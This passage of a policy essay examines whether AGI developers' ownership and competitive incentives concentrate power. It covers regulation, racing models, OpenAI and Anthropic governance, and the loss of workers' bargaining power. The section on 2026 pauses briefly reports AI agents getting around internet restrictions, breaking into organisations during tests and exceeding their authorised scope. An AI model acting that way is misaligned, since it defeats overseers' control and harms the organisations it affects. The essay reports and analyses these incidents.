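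Shareholders' votes also depend on how many shares they own, so someone with $100 invested can't stop a company from selling a harmful system, and shareholders as a group profit from the sale. Open investment would spread some of the income from AGI, but by itself it would give most people almost no say in how companies use AGI.

### A state that is neither too strong nor too weak

Bostrom's model requires a state strong enough to enforce contracts but limited enough to obey its own courts. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier ask whether AGI would leave such a state in place. They start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check.

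Bullock, Hammond and Krier think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could become despotic by using it for surveillance and control on a scale never possible before. Or companies and other private groups could use it so much better than officials do that the government could no longer enforce its laws and would lose its legitimacy. Keeping AGI away from the state to prevent the first danger would make the second more likely.

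AI could create risks throughout government, from individual decisions to elections. A benefits officer, for example, decides whether someone had a good excuse for sending a form late. If software makes that decision, claimants may get faster and more consistent answers, but the discretion moves from thousands of officers to the few people who design the system. The government also loses an official who might have refused an unlawful order. AI-generated submissions could flood public consultations, as Aguirre fears, but AI could also help officials read every letter.

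They want governments to adopt AI and change in the process. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and regulation that adapts as the technology does. They don't think AGI requires a new economic system, or that free societies are bound to fail to manage its risks.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed rules in the same spirit. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and create an "off switch" for such weapons elsewhere, which judges or a legal panel might control. He would stop police and other agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies. He would also give anyone facing adverse government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. If a tax office used AI to audit a café, the owner could use an equally good model to defend herself. This rule is meant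 to keep state and society in balance, though the tax office might still win by running far more copies of the model than she could.

Of the arguments for existing institutions, this one gives the most weight to the political part of the ownership objection. Its weakness is that it relies on society being strong enough to keep the government in check. People have done this partly by striking, refusing to pay taxes and organising, and these tactics work best when the government needs their cooperation. If AGI removed that need, better-designed agencies could slow a slide towards despotism, but they would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled them.

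### The developers' case for building

The people who run the leading AI companies do not claim that AGI is safe by default. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether society is ready. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, judged the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

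Amodei supports building AI despite the risks because he thinks somebody will build it regardless. In the September essay he argues that refusing would either deprive people of the benefits, which he thinks could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, or put AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes careful developers can make the risks very small, and that a careful company can start what he calls a *race to the top*, in which rivals copy its good practices because recruits and customers ask for them.

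The Anthropic co-founder does want to slow AI development. His September plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI had said earlier in 2026 that the world might need to pace AI at some point. By then, both companies had paused some of their own work. In his principles, Altman relies mainly on broad access to spread power. But people with access to AI are more like tenants than owners, because the company can raise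 the price or cut them off.

Amodei takes the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The precedent is mixed. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had found many of its problems but had not made it fix them in time. Bank supervisors also have government authority, which an evaluator invited by a company may lack.

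Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, has had two consecutive profitable quarters, and is preparing to sell shares by describing a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure also matters for the ownership objection, because the world spends only about $6 trillion a year on all information technology. Most of the rest would have to come from other spending, most obviously wages.

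*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) studies two essays by developers, one of them written by Amodei in 2024, and criticizes both for not mentioning competitors, revenue or investors. Amodei's later essays do discuss commercial pressure, so this criticism is partly out of date. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes the more basic objection that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks acceptable. He also thinks Anthropic's "race to the top" speeds up the race to superintelligence.

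Amodei concedes more about the economy than many of his critics might expect. In the June essay he writes that AI may cause lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts, and that the world could get stuck with "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". His remedies include tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and insurance that tops up the pay of people forced into worse jobs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add either accounts that give everyone some capital or a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also says that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. He is blunter about owners in his January essay, saying that those at the front of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power", in a passage quoted in cyanbane's blog post *soup of numbers and operations*.

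Amodei would give regulators more power over some of these problems than others. He wants the government to be able to block a model, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, but only for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The regulator could not block a model for putting most accountants out of work or giving one company too much power. These narrow limits make sense, because a government that could block models on economic grounds could use that power to reward its friends. But under them, the government could stop a dangerous model before release, while people harmed by an obedient one would have to wait for a tax or a benefit that Congress might never pass.

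### What the law can do now

The European Union has the strongest powers over developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and have the model taken off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% of reported revenue would be about $2 billion. The code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Other parts of the Act prohibit social scoring and restrict police use of live facial recognition in public places. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, where a government determined to hold on to power would have the most to gain.

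The United States has no comparable federal law, so the states have acted first. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that California and New York already require leading developers to test their models and to publish a summary of the results and a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its reported revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported in early 2026, with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, but he argued in June that transparency was no longer enough.

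Safety laws can unintentionally affect ownership if they cost small companies more than large ones. Lawfare notes that the California and New York laws spare companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but that startups dispute whether this frees them from the burden.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases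 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump had rejected Amodei's proposal for a slowdown earlier that month on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Rules about safety and rules about power

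| Measure | What it does to developers | Effect on ownership or income | Effect on political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can inspect models, order changes, remove them from the market and impose fines | None directly | Limits some manipulation and surveillance, but not for national security |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers must disclose information about safety | None directly; possibly some burden on small rivals | Voters learn more about the risks |
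| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls and outside audits | None | None |
| Amodei's proposals of June 2026 (not law) | Government could block a model for four safety risks | Taxes, income support, perhaps capital for everyone | Limits on state surveillance and domestic weapons |

The laws in the table are almost entirely about safety. If every developer obeyed all of them, a company could still build obedient AGI, sell it to every insurer in the country and keep the profits. Amodei's five principles for legislation, published in November, have the same gap. They cover risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improvement, and pacing. According to thezvi, Amodei regards them as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules.

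Defenders of existing institutions can fairly answer that laws about ownership and income don't need to mention AI to apply to it. Competition authorities can block a merger between two developers or try to break up a monopoly. Governments already tax profits and pay unemployment benefits, and a legislature that wanted to share the gains from AGI could raise both.

Congress would have to act, because existing tax rates suit an economy in which most people work. Suppose a company pays a worker $100 and the government collects $30 of it in income and payroll taxes. The company replaces the worker with a system that costs $20 and keeps the other $80 as profit. At the American federal rate of 21% on company profits, the government collects about $17 from the company, and at most another $4 from the seller of the system. Taxes on shareholders might bring in more, but often only years later, when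 they sell their shares. Revenue would fall just as more people needed support. Congress could correct this by changing a few numbers in the tax code. Whether it did would depend on how much influence the displaced workers still had, compared with the companies that would pay.

None of the measures in the table limits that second kind of influence. Since 2010, American companies have been allowed to spend unlimited amounts on independent political campaigns. Amodei says that Anthropic intends to provide "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on testing and job displacement. Many critics of AGI would support some of those proposals, but a developer would still be helping to pay for the campaign over how the government should restrain developers.

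## Whether competition overrides developers' own limits

Until legislators pass stronger laws, most of the limits on what American developers build are ones they set themselves. If profit, rivalry or the pursuit of power drives the people building AGI, as Premise 2 of the ownership objection holds, developers will probably abandon these limits when they conflict with those aims. Some of these people have also warned that AGI could be catastrophic. A company can believe such warnings and prefer a slower pace but still race, so racing doesn't show that its warnings are insincere.

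### Why a company might build what it calls dangerous

Suppose two firms are trying to build AGI, and each can hold back or race. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If there is a disaster, each firm loses 100, whichever of them causes it.

- If both hold back, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%. Each expects 50 − 5 = 45.
- If only one races, it wins 90% of the time and the risk is 12%. It expects 90 − 12 = 78, and its rival expects 10 − 12 = −2.
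- If both race, each wins half the time and the risk is 20%. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30.

| What a firm does | Its payoff if the other holds back | Its payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 45 | −2 |
| Races | 78 | 30 |

Racing earns a firm 33 more than holding back if the other firm holds back, and 32 more if the other firm races. So both race, and each expects 30, though each could expect 45 if both held back. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both firms would gladly sign an agreement that bound them both, but a firm that committed to holding back alone would go from 30 to −2.

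Most of the incentive to race comes from the prize. A firm that races against a cautious rival gains 40 from its better chance of winning, all of which the rival loses, and itself loses only 7 from the extra risk. It would still gain overall if it also counted the 7 that its rival loses from that risk.

### Raising the cost of a disaster

Now suppose a disaster costs each firm 1,000 and nothing else changes. If both hold back, each expects 50 − 50 = 0. If one races alone, it expects 90 − 120 = −30 and its rival expects 10 − 120 = −110. If both race, each expects 50 − 200 = −150. Holding back is now better whatever the other firm does, because a firm that holds back expects 0 rather than −30 if its rival also holds back, and −110 rather than −150 if its rival races.

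The firms are as greedy as before and the technology is as dangerous, but the loss is larger, and governments can change its size. With these numbers, racing is always better if the loss is below 500, and holding back is always better if it is above about 571.

Liability is the obvious way to increase what developers stand to lose from a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competition can force firms to deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by it, and in which well-designed private liability deters them. Nobody would be left to sue after extinction, but liability for smaller disasters can still make extinction less likely, because both could come from the same underlying failure and a company that guards against one also reduces the risk of the other.

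A harder problem is that a company can't lose more than it has. If a firm worth 100 causes a loss of 1,000, it goes bankrupt and its owners don't bear the other 900. To correct this, governments would have to make developers buy insurance, or punish risky conduct before anything went wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should by itself lead firms to spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from quality. But firms neglect catastrophic risks, and the evidence for this includes reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

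According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But if courts treated a company's public warnings as proof of what it knew, companies might stop giving them.

Even an executive who would die in the disaster won't count it as a reason not to race if they think a rival would cause it anyway. Nor will one who thinks their own company is the careful one, since they may believe that winning makes the disaster less likely. Both beliefs are convenient for people who want to race, but that doesn't make them false.

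### When there are more than two firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a market with any number of firms. It assumes each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

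They also find a critical market size, which seems to mean a number of competing firms. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below that size, but above it they race even though they expect to lose.

The earlier example shows how this might happen, though its numbers are not the paper's. If six firms race, the risk of disaster is still 20% and the loss is still 100, each firm has a one-in-six chance of the prize and expects about 17 − 20 = −3. All six would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits gives up its 17 and still suffers from any disaster the others cause. If its departure cut the risk to 18%, it would expect −18 instead of −3. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of its authors work, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

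Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With only a few firms, extra resources may go partly to safety. This complicates the case for Aguirre's caps on compute, which would delay AGI but might also leave each firm with less to spend on making it safe.

### What one careful developer can achieve

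In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Management Science, 2025), Joshua Gans asks whether a developer willing to give up profit could contain rivals that aren't. He concludes that it could not, even under the favourable assumptions that the dangers are real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some funders will pay for them whether or not this maximises profit.

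The careful developer doesn't deter for-profit firms from building unrestricted systems, because the firms can foresee that it couldn't compete for some customers once those systems were released. Suppose an unrestricted system does some profitable work that the safe one refuses. To attract customers who want that work, the careful developer would have to cut its price further than its funders could afford.

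The result is hard to dismiss because its assumptions favor the careful developer so strongly. But it is about competition for customers, so it isn't an argument against a law that restricts every developer's products. It is a bigger problem for Amodei's *race to the top*. Rivals may copy a careful company's practices when they make a product more reliable, but are less likely to when customers want what the careful company refuses to sell.

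Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what a single firm can do. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly gives its competitors a reason to slow down too. That can't happen in the two-firm example, where firms can only race or hold back, but real firms can slow down by degrees.

Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition by modeling three developers during the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much of their compute goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If only one developer follows the slower pace, the others slow down only partway,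 and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

These numbers are not forecasts, because Li Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that developers choose the speed he has assumed. The model therefore shows what would follow if competition were that strong, but not whether it is. His more general finding is that removing the contest for the prize, before developers come to count the full risk they cause, closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The share is smaller if developers come to count that risk first.

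Developers could end the contest by all publishing their discoveries immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and in the model all of them slow to the common pace. This supports the reformers who think changing what developers can own would change how they behave. But Li Gan points out that real developers publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

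Firms can also watch and respond to each other, which a model with a single choice leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time and face a shared risk once their systems get ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down even if the other didn't. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a good argument for putting outside evaluators inside the companies, if they can tell outsiders what they find.

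### Harm that falls on other people

In all these models a disaster also hurts the developers, so they have some reason to avoid it. But the ownership objection is mostly about harm to other people. If the harm in the two-firm example fell entirely on outsiders, each firm would expect 50 whether both held back or both raced. They would still race, because a firm that raced while the other held back would expect 90, but they would no longer have a reason to want an agreement.

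Claims clerks dismissed by an insurer are in this position. Their wages are part of what the developers are competing for, because the insurer buys the system to avoid paying those wages. Even Li Gan's common rule is the one that serves the developers best as a group, and it leaves out losses to everyone else. So an industry agreement to slow down could make AGI much safer while doing little to address the ownership objection, except give governments more time to act.

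### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board kept control. Its directors were supposed to put the mission before profit and had the legal power to do so.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and all but one of the original directors eventually left. Fried and Reiter compare this to a dispute at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to end sales in Israel. That provoked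 its owner, Unilever, into guaranteeing that sales there would continue indefinitely. In both cases, they argue, the directors harmed investors and also set back their own mission. At OpenAI, the researchers who seemed to care most about safety later left, some to start possible competitors.

The episode is strong evidence that a legal power to stop may not be enough when staff can take their skills to a rival. It is less clear that the employees were choosing speed over safety, since many also had shares to lose and thought the board had handled the dismissal badly. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will give profit more weight over time because nothing restrains the power of such stakeholders.

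In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have sidelined the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles a year later. The likely reason is that investors didn't want them. According to 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *OpenAI*, two state attorneys general blocked the plan and made the company accept 20 requirements. OpenAI did remove the caps on investors' returns. But according to *The OpenAI governance transition*, the nonprofit still appoints every member of the for-profit's board, a safety committee can veto any release, and the board must put the mission first on safety questions.

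What OpenAI said it needed changed as competition grew, much as the theory predicts. Public officials preserved much of what it wanted to give up. They could do this because OpenAI had started as a charity, and they lack that power over Google and xAI.

### Anthropic's pledge and its trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and designed their company to resist competitive pressure. Its safety policy included a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

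In terms of the two-firm example, Anthropic had promised to hold back whatever its rival did, and now promised to do so only when it could bear the loss. Its defenders can say that a unilateral pause would give the lead to a less careful developer, but such a pause can still reduce the risk. In the example, a firm that holds back while its rival races cuts the risk from 20% to 12% and leaves itself 32 worse off. Whether a real pause would do as much good depends on how fast the rivals would catch up and how careful they are.

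Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded company of its kind and reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Buyers of these shares get little control. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe how the company separates voting rights from financial stakes.

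| Holder | What it can decide | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None through this share, though they also own ordinary shares |
| Ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9% | Full |
| Employees' special shares | Votes on a few matters | None through these shares |
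| Strategic partners' special shares | Almost nothing | Full |

The trust's members are supposed to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive, but directors they choose presumably could, since boards normally have that power. If the members thought a release was reckless, they could also replace the directors who approved it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's filing, adds that directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions if the trust's special share passed to someone who didn't support the mission.

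The trust is weaker than this makes it sound. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of that filing, thezvi writes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Fried and Reiter earlier described a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove the trust's power. They saw that this protects investors from a repeat of OpenAI's crisis but makes the trust less able to protect anybody else. Anthropic had not had such a crisis when they wrote in May 2026, so nobody knows how the trust would behave in one. thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair comes from global health, and Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank.

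Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so if the listing makes the company race harder, it will be for other reasons. Anthropic has promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing, much of it even if unused, which makes a long pause expensive. Its staff hold shares whose price they can now check every day. According to thezvi, the filing also claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and makes clear that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company will not pace itself unless the whole industry does.

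Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports a different message from Amodei on the day of the listing. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems are safe and will remain under human control, and not to bend to business or political pressure. He argued that the money strengthened the company's resolve, and he has a point, since a company with a lot of cash can survive a pause that would ruin a poorer one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* also says the filing warned investors that the company's decisions might conflict with their financial interests. But this promise is harder to check than the one Anthropic dropped in February, because Anthropic decides how long is necessary and outsiders would find it difficult to show that it had broken its word.

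### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, which suggests that racing is not always the better choice for a developer. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

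In September one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company said it would pause all other training and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

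These decisions refute the crudest version of the theory, in which developers ignore every danger. They are weaker evidence that developers will sacrifice their own interests. A carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes stops production because selling the cars would cost it more than the delay. Similarly, a developer whose agents break into other companies risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, since businesses have good reason not to buy a system that exceeds its instructions.

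Shelving the release may have hurt OpenAI more than the August pauses did. thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model afterwards and would keep its lead at least until OpenAI released its next models. A company that cared only about being ahead might have added some restrictions to GPT-6.1 Astra and released it anyway. But outsiders don't know how badly the model did in the tests, so they can't tell whether OpenAI gave up a good product or a defective one.

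"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter asking the US government to help develop a way to slow AI down, had more than 1,300 signatories by September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies caught in a race may want common rules out of self-interest. The same could be true of their staff, so support for the letter is compatible with the theory. Some critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the largest companies from new competitors.

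Still, the letter shows that many of the people who would have to race want a way to stop. In 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave. If researchers made the same threat whenever a company abandoned a safety commitment, companies would have a much stronger reason to keep their commitments. Signing a letter to the government is a much smaller step than threatening to quit, and that threat will become less effective as AI does more of the research.

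### Telling restraint from convenience

A developer shows restraint when it gives up a gain that its rivals are free to take, and when that gain is worth more to it than avoiding embarrassment or legal trouble. By that standard, the two-week pause in August shows very little restraint, and the shelved release shows somewhat more.

A company that decides after an incident how long to pause can choose a length that suits it. A pause would be more convincing if the company had announced beforehand which test result would trigger it and what would have to change before work resumed, and if outsiders could see the results. The best evidence would be a company keeping to such a rule after a rival took the lead. Anthropic once had a rule roughly of this kind but removed it before it faced that situation, so the change in February 2026 is stronger evidence than the pauses that followed.

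Developers' support for regulation also needs careful interpretation. A developer gives up nothing by backing rules it already meets or rules that burden small competitors more, but it gives up a lot by backing a limit on its own most profitable plans, even if the limit also binds everyone else. Amodei's call for an industry-wide limit on speed is closer to the second case, but his company gives up nothing until governments adopt such a limit.

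All the pauses in 2026 followed failures of control or security. Neither company would have had the same reason to stop for an obedient system that could do the work of every claims department in the country. The relevant evidence for the ownership objection is a developer refusing to sell a working system to a willing customer because of what it would do to somebody else. Anthropic's refusal to allow domestic surveillance, which lost it its government contracts, is the clearest example so far because it protected people who weren't its customers. Neither company has announced a comparable limit on selling systems that replace workers. Such a limit would reduce the business that both are trying to build.

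## Whether people keep bargaining power when their work is not needed

If developers sell AGI that does people's work for less, employers will no longer have to pay people enough to keep them. Governments might have less reason to educate people and keep them healthy, since they would collect little tax from wages. Many critics of AGI think most people would lose their bargaining power this way. Some economists reply that people could have well-paid jobs even if machines did everything better. Other people would rely on the vote to preserve bargaining power.

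### The intelligence curse

The fullest account of this fear is *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), two writers on AI policy. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people out of self-interest rather than kindness, because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling.

Most governments get their money by taxing what people produce, so they gain when people produce more. That gives them a reason to build schools and roads, run honest courts and let people start businesses. People who benefit from these things have more to bargain with, and can sometimes make a government do things that cost it money. Companies behave similarly. Silicon Valley firms have given programmers free meals and done their laundry. Doing laundry adds little to revenue, but programmers who like the perks may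 not leave for a competitor.

AGI would remove the financial reason to compete for workers or train them. If a system did an analyst's job for $10,000 a year, companies wouldn't need to compete for analysts and governments would gain little by training them. Drago and Laine call this the *intelligence curse*, after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have bad governments and poor citizens. They expect governments to tax AI companies and their customers instead of workers. In 2022, company taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia's gets 75%.

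A preference for human workers in some jobs would do little to preserve people's bargaining power. Most parents would rather have a human teacher than a machine, but someone has to pay the teacher. Drago and Laine think governments would have no incentive to fund schools that prepared children for jobs that no longer existed. Parents without wages couldn't pay either. A government that wanted to fund schools anyway, or give everyone an income, might fear falling behind a rival that spent the money on computers.

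Drago and Laine also expect this loss of bargaining power to last. Today, a person with talent and no money can become powerful, because talent is surprisingly hard to buy. An investor has to find a gifted founder, recognise the gift and persuade the founder to take the money. With AGI, the investor could buy as many copies of a gifted worker as they could afford, and people who owned a lot when AGI arrived would stay ahead of everyone who didn't. Drago and Laine don't expect governments to correct this. They cite the historical study *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

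This is an argument about incentives, and Drago and Laine admit that incentives don't decide everything. But some historical evidence supports them. Bronze was scarce, so ancient rulers could equip only a small elite of warriors, who then dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and economic inequality fell. In this case, at least, power seems to have spread when rulers needed more people.

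American slavery fits less well with the idea that being needed gives people bargaining power. Slaveholders needed the work of the people they enslaved, who got very little in return because they couldn't leave or refuse. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold what others need. They can also withhold things other than work, such as votes. So the argument needs to show that voting would no longer give people bargaining power once employers and governments didn't need their labour.

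### Why the rich might stop paying

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, tries to show this in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and thinks that AI may also create great abundance and freedom.

Carvalho's main point is that the rich have always depended on other people. A feudal lord had great power over his peasants, but he specialised in violence and needed them to grow his food. He also needed a steward to manage the estate, a clerk to keep the accounts and a blacksmith, and custom obliged him to give something in return. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites accepted democracy and redistribution partly because they feared riots and strikes, which would have stopped their factories. If AGI and robots ran the factories, strikes would no longer stop them. Carvalho concludes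 that elites would have no material interest in public schools, health care or pensions, and no incentive to support a universal basic income.

He doesn't expect sympathy to replace lost bargaining power, because owners who employ nobody would meet fewer people unlike themselves and feel less loyalty to them.

They might also be hard to tax. Suppose a family owns a car factory. It sells the cars and uses the profit to buy food and pay cooks and gardeners, and the government taxes many of these transactions. The family then converts the factory to make robots, which cook, clean and grow food on the family's land. Since the family buys and sells much less, the government collects much less tax.

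The example is slightly oversimplified. The family would still have to buy chips and metals, because even a large robot workforce couldn't produce everything efficiently on one estate. A government could also tax the land and the factory, which are hard to hide. Carvalho's point about strikes is harder to answer, because strikers win concessions by stopping work that somebody wants done.

People might become less useful even before AGI arrives. Carvalho describes a student deciding whether to learn programming when an AI system improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85%. The student now has less reason to learn. If many students give up, the next generation will be worse at programming and the same system will beat 95% of them, so employers will automate more. This is speculative, since people may also learn faster with AI's help. Programs have beaten the best chess players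 since the 1990s and people still study chess, but very few do so to earn a living.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. They say AI could weaken both of the ways in which people keep institutions working for them. One is explicit control, through voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit influence, which people have because economies, cultures and states have needed their participation to function.

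A country where AI does nearly all the work could still hold elections in which everyone can vote and officials count the votes honestly. But the parties might get their money from AI companies and their policies from AI advisers, and voters might form their opinions from material that AI systems have written. Whichever party won would have to keep the AI companies happy, because they would supply most of the tax revenue. Elections would then change much less than they used to.

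Kulveit and colleagues also separate relative from absolute disempowerment. A person whose income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold has lost relative influence but lives better than before. Absolute disempowerment would leave people unable to secure even their basic needs. Relative disempowerment is much easier to predict, but a critic who expects only that has to explain why people should mind losing influence if they become richer. The best answer is probably that they couldn't stop a later change that made them poor.

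This argument is broader than the ownership objection, because owners could lose their influence too, like Aguirre's chief executive who always clicks "yes, go ahead". Drago and Laine predict something close to a milder version, in which owners keep their influence and everyone else loses it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind show society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". He points out that they include feedback that worsens the situation but none that counters it. People who see their jobs disappearing may organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology. They may also act on their expectations, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from people's expectation of very advanced AI,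 before anyone has built it.

He is right that gradual change gives people time to resist, which makes a smooth decline less likely. But resistance can fail, and it would get harder as employers and governments needed people less. A general strike in 2027 would badly damage the economy, but the same strike might do very little damage after AGI had taken most of the strikers' jobs. The objection is therefore most convincing if people see the decline coming and resist while their work is still needed.

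### What oil did to governments

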